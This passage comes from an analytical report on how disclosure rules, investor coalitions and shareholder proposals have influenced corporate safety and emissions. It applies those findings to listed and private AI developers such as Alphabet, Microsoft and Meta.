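Small plants emit little, so the increase matters less than the percentages suggest. A quarter of 20,000 tons is 5,000 tons, while 7% of a million tons is 70,000. But anyone who read only the published figures would have overestimated the improvement.

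Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies under the same American programme reduced their emissions relative to the size of their business more than other companies did, but didn't reduce their total emissions. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that emissions at individual facilities fell by 7.9% after disclosure. Both results could be right if companies moved production to sites outside the programme, or if they grew.

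Disclosures made in words are even easier to make useless than those made in figures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of AI incidents with companies' filings, describes earlier research on cybersecurity. Companies that warned investors about cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warnings contained some information. In 2011 the SEC issued guidance that led companies to include a warning whether or not they were especially exposed, and the link weakened. A company can produce a boilerplate warning like this without learning anything about its own security.

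### Who read the disclosures

Listed companies tended to respond more strongly. The rivers improved more where more of the wells had listed owners, and American power plants with listed owners cut their emission rates more than other plants. This could mean that shareholders applied pressure, and a group of investors began assessing fracking companies' disclosures in 2013, in a campaign called Disclosing the Facts. But listed companies also tend to be bigger and better known, which makes them easier targets for people other than shareholders.

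The evidence for local pressure is stronger. After the fracking rules, Bonetti and colleagues found more local newspaper articles about fracking's environmental effects, more volunteers at local anti-fracking groups and more protests. Rivers improved more in areas that had a local newspaper or environmental group before the rules, so the improvement can't have brought the newspapers or groups there. Rivers also improved further each time FracFocus, the website that holds most of the forms, became easier to use. In 2015, after repeated complaints from SkyTruth, an environmental group, FracFocus released its chemical data as a single machine-readable database. Investors who want outsiders to check a company's answers should therefore ask for the answers in a machine-readable database.

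Regulators learned nothing from the mine rule, since their own inspectors had collected the data. The threat of new regulation probably mattered more. Tomar concludes that facilities cut emissions partly because their owners were concerned about future legislation. He also finds that managers used the published figures to compare themselves with competitors, and that measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect. Measurement alone may still lead managers to fix a problem if the results alarm them, but carbon dioxide figures seldom do.

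### From common injuries to rare catastrophes

An investor's letter would probably do less than these laws did, because the companies with the most to hide can ignore it. Only about a third of the mining companies that might have had tailings dams disclosed them in full. The mine owners subject to these laws had to disclose, and they couldn't distort the figures much because federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year. AI incidents mostly come to light through sources other than companies, which reported fewer than 2% of those that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

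Only a handful of companies are frontier developers (those that train the most capable AI models), compared with 151 mine owners and thousands of mines, so a rule that covered every frontier developer would also leave no comparison group. Christensen and colleagues add that their findings may not apply to private companies, which have no share price to protect. This limits what investors can learn from the mine study about developers that are still private.

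The hardest problem is that the harms in these studies happen often. A mine with many injuries looks bad within a year, and its managers can soon see whether a change has helped. Catastrophes are rare, so publishing a count of them doesn't create the same pressure. Suppose a careless mine has a 1% chance of a major explosion each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, about 90% of careless mines and 99% of careful ones will have the same record of no explosions.

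Researchers would have just as much trouble detecting an effect on disasters. The United States had five mine disasters between 2000 and 2014, or one every three years. If publication reduced disasters by 13%, as it did injuries, researchers would need data on about 870 disasters before the rule and 760 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At one disaster every three years, 870 disasters would take about 2,600 years to occur.

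Publication might also have no effect on disasters, because they often have different causes from everyday injuries. Better gloves and guards on conveyor belts prevent injuries, but they don't stop methane from exploding. When BP's well blew out in 2010, executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an accident that cost anyone a day's work. Publication could even make a disaster more likely, because a mine manager could improve the published figures by moving money from gas monitoring to preventing falls.

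Some common failures, such as a gas reading above the legal limit or a broken alarm, have the same causes as disasters. They happen often enough to count, and a company that reduces them has probably made an explosion less likely. Investors who worry about catastrophes should therefore ask how often these failures happen rather than how many injuries occur. This requires knowing which failures are warning signs, and mining engineers have learned many of them from accidents that have killed more than 100,000 workers in American mines since 1900. AI developers have no comparable history of catastrophes, so they have to guess which small failures would come before a large one.

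## Does it help when a few investors own much of an industry?

An investor that owns much of an industry has more to lose from accidents than one that owns part of a single company. That should make it more willing to pay for safety, but large investors often do less than their interests suggest. Most of the evidence comes from climate change, where investors have pressed companies hard and researchers can measure emissions.

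### When preventing an accident pays

Suppose a fund owns 5% of a company that is heading for a $10 million accident. Avoiding the accident would save the fund $500,000, so the fund won't spend $1 million to prevent it, even though the shareholders together would gain ten times the cost. The other shareholders can make the same calculation, and each would rather someone else paid, which economists call free riding.

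If the accident also damaged many other companies and cost the whole stock market $10 billion, a fund that owns 5% of the market would save $500 million by preventing it. Spending $1 million on the attempt would then be worthwhile if the chance of success were above 0.2% (1 ÷ 500).

Few funds own 5% of the market, and the stake needed to break even depends on the chance of preventing the accident. If the $1 million has a 1% chance of doing so, the expected saving to the market is $100 million, and a fund must own at least 1% of the market to break even. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, with about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, would meet that threshold. Most pension funds would have to share the expense, which is a good reason to form a coalition.

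The calculation counts only damage that shows up in share prices, and it assumes that the damage spreads beyond one company, which it rarely does. The Brumadinho collapse mostly hurt Vale's own shares, so owning the rest of the market gave investors little extra financial reason to prevent it. Climate change fits the argument better, and a serious AI accident might too.

### What the fund manager earns

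BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, often called the Big Three, run most of the large index funds. Their clients get most of any gain. Suppose a manager that charges 0.1% a year prevents the $10 billion accident. Its clients are $500 million better off, and it earns an extra $500,000 a year in fees, or $5 million over ten years. The manager therefore needs a 20% chance of success to justify spending $1 million, while a pension fund that kept the whole gain would need only 0.2%. Many index funds charge less than 0.1%, so their managers would need an even higher chance.

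*The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why fund managers might act anyway. Even a tiny fee on trillions of dollars is a lot of money. A manager can ask hundreds of companies the same climate question, so each answer takes little effort to get. A manager that does nothing may also lose clients who care about the environment. These points are reasonable, though the last one gives the manager an incentive to look active, which is easier than preventing accidents.

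Index funds, which held 92% of the shares BlackRock managed in 2019, have little freedom to sell. They therefore can't escape the damage from a company's conduct, but they can still vote. In 2017 BlackRock voted against two ExxonMobil directors because the company didn't allow its directors to discuss climate strategy with shareholders. Exxon then allowed the meetings, which was a small concession.

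### Emissions at companies the Big Three own

The Big Three are common owners, meaning that they hold stakes in many companies, including competitors. Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021), in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, tested whether companies polluted less when the Big Three owned more of them, using emissions data from 2005 to 2018 for companies in 24 countries.

On average, the Big Three owned 4.8% of each large company. When their stake in a company rose by about two percentage points, its emissions the following year were about 2% lower. The link appeared only where they together held more than about 3% to 4% of a company, and only in the later years of the study, when they were making more public commitments on the environment. They were also more likely to call or meet with companies that emitted more. These findings are consistent with the Big Three having some influence.

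But some other factor might have caused both the larger stakes and the lower emissions. Ormazabal and colleagues tried to rule this out using two American share indexes. Each year the index company Russell puts the 1,000 largest companies in one index and the next 2,000 in another. Funds that track these indexes buy many shares of the company ranked 1,001, because it is among the largest in its index, but very few of the company ranked 1,000, because it is the smallest in the other. Near the cutoff, small and fairly random movements in share prices decide which index a company joins.

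The Big Three owned almost one percentage point more of the companies just below the line, and each extra point was followed by a fall in emissions of about 7%. That is several times larger than most of the study's other estimates. The researchers suggest that smaller American companies might respond more strongly, but say that estimation error could also explain the gap. One extra point of ownership by managers who seldom backed climate proposals seems unlikely to have cut emissions so much. The researchers also say their evidence isn't enough to show that ownership caused the fall.

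### Investors who press companies together

Investors in a coalition can share the cost of pressing a company, but each may still leave the work to the others. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) studied 31 joint projects on environmental and social issues that the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) organised between 2007 and 2015. In total, 224 investment organisations took part and 960 companies were targeted. A typical approach to a company involved 26 investors and lasted about two years.

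PRI recorded success in 52.7% of cases. In 15 projects it assigned one or more investors to lead, which raised the success rate by 23% to 31% after the researchers allowed for differences between the companies and coalitions. Leaders did better when they came from the same country as the company, and they tended to own larger stakes in it. Because PRI decided which projects had leaders, the comparison is better than one in which keen investors volunteered to lead the most promising projects. The result suggests that making somebody responsible is the best way to reduce free riding.

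The 52.7% figure is much weaker evidence of whether the campaigns worked, because some companies would have met the investors' goals anyway. In an earlier study of one large manager's private talks with American companies, the same three researchers counted success in only 18% of cases. The two studies covered different goals, companies and years, so their success rates don't show that coalitions are three times as effective.

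Dimson and colleagues also found that investment managers attracted more money after successful campaigns, and that those with experience leading campaigns attracted even more. So a manager that leads a campaign can gain more money to manage, as well as avoid its share of the losses from any accident the campaign prevents.

### The largest climate coalition

The investor coalition Climate Action 100+ began in December 2017 with 225 members managing $26 trillion, and by 2023 it had more than 700 managing $68 trillion. It asks the world's largest corporate polluters to set targets for reducing emissions, disclose their climate risks and make their boards responsible for them. Its members' stake in these companies rose from about 4% to 19.5%, mainly because several very large American asset managers joined. If a coalition's size makes its requests more effective, the effect should be visible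 in how these companies responded.

*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) evaluates the coalition with the difference-in-differences method that researchers used for the mine safety rules. It compares the companies the coalition targeted with other large polluters in the same industries.

The way the coalition chose its targets made the evaluation much stronger. It first picked the 100 largest emitters in a single database. Emissions estimates were so uncertain that only 46 of the coalition's companies were in the top 100 of a rival database, so it was partly luck whether a big polluter made the list. Six months later the coalition added 61 more, known as the Plus companies, which its members had chosen themselves without publishing clear criteria.

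Hastreiter found no significant effect on disclosure or on carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output, such as per tonne of steel). Companies set more ambitious targets for 2035 and 2050, but not for 2025. Most of this improvement came from the Plus companies. Their 2050 targets improved by 1.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely targets varied between companies), while those of the first 100 improved by 0.42, a marginally significant result.

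The investors might have picked Plus companies that were about to set targets anyway. They might also have picked companies that were likely to respond to pressure, and some told Hastreiter that choosing well was part of the "art of engagement". The data are consistent with both explanations. Even if the second is right, the coalition mostly influenced companies that were already receptive, and only got them to make promises that come due after today's executives have left.

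Larger collective ownership didn't make the coalition more effective either. When a big manager joined, the coalition's share of each company rose by whatever that manager already owned, but companies where it rose more generally didn't improve more. This seems to contradict the study of the Big Three. Both findings could be right if BlackRock's influence came from its own meetings, which it could hold whether or not it belonged to a coalition. Some members may also have joined and then put no pressure on companies, even though their trillions counted toward the coalition's total.

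Kevin Chuah, a researcher at the Wharton School, and his co-authors found, however, that companies targeted by the coalition did reduce their emissions relative to revenue, particularly in countries with more climate laws. *Does Shareholder Engagement Reduce Emissions?*, a podcast from the Investor Group on Climate Change, which helps run the coalition, describes the study's design as causal. Hastreiter treats the study's findings as suggestive, because the researchers didn't examine how the coalition chose its targets and compared those targets with companies that may have faced different problems.

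Hastreiter also objects to measuring emissions against revenue. If the price of oil doubles, an oil company's emissions per dollar halve even if it pumps the same amount of oil. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because he also tried a revenue-based measure and still found no significant effect. The choice of comparison companies may matter more. His employer supplies data to Climate Action 100+, so he had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

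His finding on emissions is still a weak test of the coalition, because the coalition did not explicitly ask companies to reduce emissions until 2023 and his main emissions data end in 2022. His finding on disclosure is more damaging to the coalition, which had asked for better disclosure from the start. He measured disclosure mainly by the share of sentences in annual reports that discussed climate. A company that replaced ten vague sentences with one precise figure would score worse on that measure, so he might have missed an improvement in quality. But the coalition also did not make companies more likely to answer a standard climate questionnaire.

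### When owners gain from weaker competition

Common owners, investors that hold shares in competing companies, can profit when those companies compete less. If two airlines cut fares to win each other's passengers, an investor that owns both loses money. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%. In 2022 Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data and concluded that common ownership had no such effect. They traced the link to the airlines' market shares rather than their ownership. Economists still disagree about the link.

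The best argument for common ownership of AI developers is probably that it could weaken competition, which could make AI safer if developers are cutting corners to beat each other. Suppose one developer delays a model for further testing and loses $10 billion in value, while a rival gains $8 billion by picking up some of its customers. An investor with 5% of the first company alone loses $500 million. An investor with 5% of both loses only $100 million, so it has much less reason to object to the delay.

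However, the same investor would also gain if both developers raised their prices, and it might prefer that to a delay. It also would not always want a slower race. If AI companies take business mainly from other industries rather than from each other, an investor that owns all of them earns more when they all hurry. A delay could also increase the danger if customers move to a more careless developer, and the common owner would lose little from the switch.

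### Why the largest managers have pulled back

The biggest managers are now less willing to press companies on environmental and social issues than they were in 2021. BlackRock reports that its support for shareholder proposals on these issues fell from 47% in 2021 to about 4% in 2024. In February 2024, State Street and JPMorgan's asset manager left Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock transferred its membership to its international business.

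Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, attributes the wider fall in support to disappointing results as well as political opposition in the United States. The problem extends to Canada, where Investors for Paris Compliance, a group that pressed banks and large emitters to keep their climate promises, announced in May 2026 that it was closing. It had concluded that holding companies to account through their investors "only works at the margins" without broader legal and regulatory action.

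American law also makes it riskier for a large asset manager to put strong pressure on a company. An investor that owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report its stake to the SEC. If it isn't trying to influence control of the company, it can usually file the short Schedule 13G. Otherwise it must file Schedule 13D, which requires more detail about its plans and faster updates. BlackRock and Vanguard own more than 5% of so many companies that losing access to the short form would be a serious burden.

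In February 2025 the SEC's staff issued guidance on who can use the short form. An investor can still tell managers what it thinks and explain how its views affect its votes. But it may lose the right to use the short form if it pressures them to adopt a policy, for example by making its support for directors depend on whether they adopt it. The guidance specifically mentions environmental and social policies. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what the guidance meant.

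The guidance mostly restrains the investors with the most votes. The Church of England Pensions Board could threaten to vote against the chairs of 183 mining companies because its stakes were tiny. A manager with 6% of each company would risk losing its simpler reporting status by doing the same. It could probably still ask a company to answer safety questions in public without risking that status, as long as it made no threat. Small investors have to be careful too, because the SEC adds their stakes together if they act as a group. But in 2023 the SEC said that merely discussing a company or meeting its managers together doesn't usually make investors a group.

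Antitrust law is a bigger worry for coalitions. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The states alleged that the three firms had used their stakes in competing coal companies and their membership of climate groups to push the companies to produce less coal, raising its price. The firms denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a few of the claims but let most of them proceed. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law.

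Republicans in Congress have similarly called Climate Action 100+ a "climate cartel", as Hastreiter notes. His results suggest that, if it was a cartel, it wasn't very effective. That might help limit damages, but it isn't a complete defence, because American law can punish competitors for agreeing to restrict output even if the agreement fails.

AI investors would face less legal risk by asking every developer the same safety questions than by asking them all to delay their next models, because answering a question doesn't restrict anyone's output. A joint delay might do far more for safety, but it would look much more like what Texas alleged about coal.

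### Who owns several AI developers

Several technology companies own parts of more than one frontier developer. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips developers use, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and a month later agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and competes with it through its own Gemini models.

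These companies also supply the developers, so they would lose sales if all the developers slowed down together. In the deal with Microsoft, for example, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing power, which runs on Nvidia's chips. Microsoft also has a much larger stake in OpenAI than in Anthropic, so it would still lose heavily if OpenAI delayed a model and customers went to Anthropic.

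Among asset managers, Fidelity has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and BlackRock's funds have invested in at least Anthropic and xAI. The Big Three also have indirect stakes through listed companies. They own about a fifth of Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, so their indirect interest in OpenAI was about 5%. But their Microsoft shares give them no vote at OpenAI, so they would have to persuade Microsoft's managers to use whatever influence Microsoft has. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' extra votes outweigh those of the Big Three.

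European pension funds and asset managers have gone further than the Big Three in applying the universal owner's argument to AI. Besides Railpen, Majority Action points to Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the British asset manager L&G. Both expect companies to assess risks to society and to use independent assessors and auditors.

Most large investors also have a strong reason to want AI to keep growing. Majority Action cites a survey of 800 institutional investors in which 96% said they were actively investing in AI-related opportunities. A company's shares can also fall if investors think it is falling behind. Google's shares fell 9% in a day, a loss of $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error. Railpen presents this as a warning about AI risk, but Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT at the time, and investors' fear that it was losing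 may have contributed as much to the fall as the error did.

An investor with a portfolio full of AI shares therefore has more to lose from both an accident and a slowdown. Suppose a disaster would halve the value of AI companies and reduce the value of everything else by 10%, while a year's delay across the industry would reduce the value of AI companies alone by 10%. The table compares two funds. The last column shows the smallest reduction in the chance of disaster that would make the delay worthwhile, calculated by dividing the cost of the delay by the loss from the disaster.

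| Share of fund in AI companies | Loss from disaster | Cost of delay | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 1% | 7 percentage points |
| 30% | 22% | 3% | 14 percentage points |

The fund with more AI shares loses more in a disaster, but its extra shares raise the cost of a delay by a larger proportion, so it needs a much larger safety benefit before it would support a delay. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the disaster also damages companies outside AI and the delay doesn't.

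The severity of the disaster matters even more. If it would wipe out both funds, the first would support the delay for a one-point reduction in risk and the second for a three-point reduction. A universal owner therefore needs some idea of how bad an AI accident could be. Railpen calls AI's long-term risks "virtually unknown" and concentrates on short- and medium-term ones. This focus may be a sensible way to start talking to companies, but it leaves out the disasters for which owning the whole market would matter most.

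## What have shareholders asked of listed AI developers, and what followed?

Since 2023, investors have filed proposals about AI every year at the large listed developers. None has won a majority at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon or Apple. Some of these companies later did part of what shareholders had asked for, but they usually had a stronger reason, such as a lawsuit, a promise to a government or a newspaper investigation.

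### What the proposals were about

Arjuna Capital, a small American investment firm, asked Microsoft to report each year on the risks that AI-generated misinformation posed to the company and the public, what it planned to do about them, and whether its efforts worked. The proposal won 21% of the shareholder vote in December 2023. Two months later, 37.5% of the vote at Apple went to a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, which asked how Apple used AI in its business and what ethical guidelines it followed.

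Microsoft's shareholders rejected three more proposals about the risks of AI in December 2024. The board had opposed them, citing existing programmes and safeguards, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. At the next meeting, in December 2025, two proposals about human rights each won more than a quarter of the votes. GeekWire reported that the other four outside proposals each received far fewer.

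Support has been lower at the other large developers. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote. The highest support in 2026 was 18.4%, for a request that Amazon report how data centres and AI would affect its climate targets.

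The latest fall in average support came mostly from the addition of less popular proposals, and probably doesn't mean that shareholders care less about AI. Support barely changed for the proposals that investors filed in both years. A request about the data used to train AI went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, while the climate request at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. The larger fall between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain, though the biggest asset managers' declining support for social and environmental proposals may have contributed.

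One of the new proposals asked Amazon to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers. Glass Lewis reports that it won 0.001% of the vote and treats this as a sign that shareholders don't want to overrule boards. But even the least popular proposal at Alphabet won 0.16%. Amazon's figure is more likely so low because the proposal was never on the company's ballot and somebody raised it at the meeting, after nearly all shareholders had voted.

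The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the request about training data. In the Microsoft version, which appears in PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*, the group asks for an annual report that "assesses the risks to the Company's operations and finances, and to public welfare" posed by using outside data unethically or improperly to develop AI. The company may leave out anything proprietary. Alphabet's board responded to the version it received by saying that the company's AI and data governance frameworks already provided comprehensive oversight.

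Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked Alphabet in 2026 for a report on the material risks of AI-generated misinformation. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, the board replied that its governance, based on the company's published AI Principles, already mitigated these risks.

The shareholders didn't ask for a number or a date, or name a model, in either request, so an outsider would have little to check. They could have asked how many complaints about training data Alphabet had received and how many it had upheld.

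But filers have a legal reason to keep their proposals general. The SEC's rule on shareholder proposals, Rule 14a-8, lets a company exclude a proposal that concerns its ordinary business or tries to micromanage it. In February 2025, SEC staff issued guidance that made exclusion easier. A proposal with 20 technical questions, like the letter to the mining companies, would be an obvious target for exclusion. The rule therefore pushes investors towards general requests, which are the least likely to get them useful information.

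None of Alphabet's ten proposals in 2026 concerned catastrophic risk, testing models for dangerous capabilities, or whether the company followed its own safety framework (its published rules for handling such capabilities). Microsoft scheduled its 2026 meeting for 8 December (Microsoft, *Annual Meeting*, 2026), with four shareholder proposals on the ballot. These concern climate disclosure, human rights checks, data operations in conflict regions, and whether one person should be both chair and chief executive (*Microsoft Aktie*, 2026). The board opposes all four.

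In its account of three years of AI votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, Glass Lewis mentions no proposal about catastrophic risk or model testing. The subjects it lists include deepfakes, discrimination, advertising, training data, energy and board oversight. The low votes therefore don't show how shareholders would vote on proposals about the most serious dangers.

### How outside shareholders voted at Alphabet

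Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together defeat any proposal. They own most of the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. At the record date for the 2026 meeting, Page had 27.4% of all votes and Brin had 25.3%, for a total of 52.7%. Glass Lewis puts the total at 52.9%.

The training-data request won 12.21% of the votes cast, and about 31% of those cast by shareholders other than Page and Brin. The two founders had about 7.47 billion of the 12.37 billion votes cast, or about 60%. Of the remaining 4.90 billion, 1.51 billion were in favour. Dividing 12.21% by the other shareholders' 47.3% of total voting power gives about 26%, which is too low because many of them didn't vote.

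This assumes that the founders cast all their votes against the proposal. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, but the assumption is fairly safe given the totals. Each founder has more than twice as many votes as the proposal received, so neither can have cast all his votes for it. The votes against a separate proposal, to give every share one vote, also only slightly exceeded the number that Class B shares carry, which suggests that Class B holders usually vote together.

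Other insiders also own Class B shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* excludes all Class B shares and calculates support at 37.6%. Support among independent shareholders is therefore probably between 31% and 38%. The table gives the same calculations for the other two requests.

| Request to Alphabet, 2026 | All votes | Without the founders | Without all Class B shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data use | 12.21% | 31% | 37.6% |
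| Report on AI misinformation | 9.26% | 23% | 28.6% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.73% | 9% | 11.5% |

Founder control has a similar effect at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry 60.8% of the votes. The training-data request won 10.2% of the votes cast. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least 26% of the other votes cast were in favour.

These numbers are much higher than the official results, but all three requests would still have lost without the founders' votes. Alphabet's dual-class shares made the defeats heavier but didn't cause them. AI proposals have also failed at Microsoft and Amazon, where ordinary shares carry equal votes. By contrast, Alphabet's founders did overrule nearly everyone else on the proposal for one vote per share, which won 31.1% officially and about 96% without the Class B shares.

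The requests might have done better if more investors had a voting policy on AI. The few policies that exist, such as those of San Francisco's pension fund and Railpen, seldom include support for requests for information. Under its own voting guidelines, Glass Lewis also waits until harm has occurred and then considers opposing directors. Norges Bank and L&G, which want companies to use outside assessors, have better grounds to support a proposal about testing, but each owns a small part of any one company. Even BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Alphabet discloses, has only 2.5% of Alphabet's votes.

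### How companies can keep a proposal off the ballot

Until November 2025, the SEC's staff informally reviewed companies' requests to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. A company would ask for a no-action letter, which said that the staff wouldn't recommend enforcement if it omitted the proposal. If the staff refused, the company nearly always included it. In January 2024 they refused Apple's request to omit the AFL-CIO proposal, which won 37.5% of the vote the next month. That was the highest support for any of these AI proposals, and the vote might never have taken place without the staff's review.

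For the 2026 season, the staff stopped judging these disputes. A company only had to state that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, and the staff would reply that they had no objection. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) says this "effectively operated like a rubber stamp". Investors who disagreed with a company's decision to leave out their proposal had to sue.

The law firm A&O Shearman found no sign that companies in general became much more aggressive about excluding proposals. Investors submitted 627 proposals, 19% fewer than in 2025, and 63.5% of them went to a vote, up from 60%. But social proposals fell by about a third, and the firm suggests that filers may have avoided subjects that companies could exclude easily. If so, the change kept proposals off ballots without any company having to reject them.

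The effect was easier to see at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, the filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. At the 2025 rate, about two would have reached it. Meta didn't try to exclude any proposals in 2026, and Alphabet filed one notice.

Six investors or groups sued that season over the exclusion of shareholder proposals. Companies settled three of the cases, largely won two, and lost one. New York City pension funds sued AT&T and soon got a proposal about workforce diversity back on the ballot. A large public fund can afford to sue, but a congregation of nuns with a few thousand dollars of shares usually can't.

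The SEC's staff reduced their role further in August 2026, when they announced that they would stop answering companies' notices at all, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026). A&O Shearman instead expects the 2026 process to continue into 2027. Either way, investors won't get a ruling from the SEC.

Then, on 16 September, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, the federal rule on when a company must put a shareholder's proposal on its ballot. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave that decision to state law and each company's governing documents. Comments closed on 20 November. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects the SEC to adopt the plan,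 possibly with changes, and opponents to challenge it in court. A&O Shearman thinks the plan is unlikely to affect the 2027 proxy season.

Investors could still send other shareholders their own ballot papers at their own expense, but a second part of the plan would make that less effective. It would let companies oppose a proposal that isn't on the company's ballot paper by using the votes that shareholders routinely hand over to management, unless a shareholder ticked a box to prevent it. The plan would also end the filing of notices of exempt solicitation, which investors use to publish their arguments through the SEC. The nuns and other investors now pressing Microsoft over human rights filed one in October 2026.

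State law could be much stricter than the federal rule. In 2025 Texas passed a law that lets listed companies incorporated in the state opt in to stricter requirements if they also have their headquarters there or list on a Texas exchange. At those that opt in, a shareholder filing a proposal must have held at least $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of them, for six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. The $1 million threshold is 500 times the lowest federal one, which is $2,000. Whether the Texas law overrides the federal rule is open to dispute, but the question would no longer matter if the SEC abolished that rule.

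The federal rule also limits repeat proposals. A company may drop one that won less than 5% of the vote the first time or less than 15% the second, if the votes took place within the past five years. Founders' votes count towards the total. The training-data request has won 12.31% and 12.21% at Alphabet, so the company could probably leave it off the ballot in 2027, even though about a third of the independent votes supported it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the request can return, but it applies the 15% test only after three years.

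A company can choose to preserve its shareholders' ability to file proposals. Microsoft agreed with Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center to keep its current ownership thresholds for filing shareholder proposals for one more year, whatever the SEC does, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Chesser hopes other companies will do the same. The agreement is useful to small investors, but they can't rely on it because Microsoft could decline to renew it after a year.

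### Whether the companies did what the investors asked

The broadest campaign is the coalition on ethical AI that the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, formed in 2022. Its first demand is that technology companies publish ethical principles for AI. More companies have done so since, but the coalition can't have caused Google and Microsoft to do it, because both had published principles in 2018. Other companies adopted principles while ChatGPT was forcing boards to discuss AI and the European Union was writing its AI Act. The coalition may have persuaded some of them, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many.

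Principles are also easy to change. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. This would not change a count of companies with published principles. The coalition later demanded explanations of how principles work in practice, as well as impact assessments. These demands are better because a company has to do something before it can answer them, but it still chooses which assessments to publish and how much of the results to reveal.

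Apple did part of what the AFL-CIO had asked. In June 2024, four months after the vote, it published responsible-AI principles and described the models behind its new product, Apple Intelligence. In July it signed the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had already negotiated with other developers. The vote may have encouraged Apple to disclose more, but a company launching an AI product would probably have published something similar anyway, as its competitors had. Apple doesn't seem to have published the report the AFL-CIO also requested on how it uses AI in its own business.

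Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after the shareholder vote on misinformation. It had promised the White House an annual report in July 2023, before the vote, so the vote does not explain the decision to publish one. In February 2024, Microsoft also joined other technology companies in publicly promising to detect and label deceptive AI content about elections. That promise comes closer to a change in conduct, but it may have had other causes, since dozens of countries were holding elections that year and politicians were demanding action from the whole industry.

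At Alphabet, the proposal on board oversight asked the company to make the board's audit committee formally responsible for AI. Alphabet created a separate Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it as a reason to reject the proposal, so the proposal might seem to have worked before anyone voted on it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls it the only one of the ten proposals that can be said to have influenced the company.

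However, Alphabet had already agreed to create that committee in 2025 to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust violations. It also promised to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. Shareholders therefore changed the board's structure by suing over something other than AI. The committee met once in 2025, so it is too early to say whether it has affected any decision about a model.

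The clearest change in conduct followed news reports about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An earlier review for Microsoft had found no evidence that the military used its technology to harm people. Microsoft opened a second review and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. This was a bigger step than publishing a report, because Microsoft lost business and upset an important customer.

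A group of Catholic nuns and other shareholders also asked Microsoft to report on whether its human rights checks work, including whether customers such as armed forces misuse its AI and cloud services. Their request won more than 26% of votes in December 2025. In June 2026 Microsoft said it would tighten its human rights controls on work with national security agencies, according to *Microsoft verschärft Menschenrechtskontrollen nach Militär-Skandal* (2026).

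The September decision came before the vote, so the vote can't have caused it. The vote may have contributed to the new controls, which followed six months later, but several other things may have too. Microsoft's employees had raised the same risks since 2024, and some had protested publicly. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties took action against the company in December 2025.

The investors themselves give most of the credit to journalists. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticizes Microsoft for finding the misuse only after the media had reported it. It also objects that Microsoft's June summary omits how the company investigated and whether the stored data helped to choose targets in Gaza, and lists general steps without deadlines. These criticisms are sensible, but the investors had requested an assessment of the checks without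 specifying which facts it had to contain, which left Microsoft a lot of discretion. They could have asked how many military contracts Microsoft had reviewed in the past year and how many it had refused, changed or suspended.

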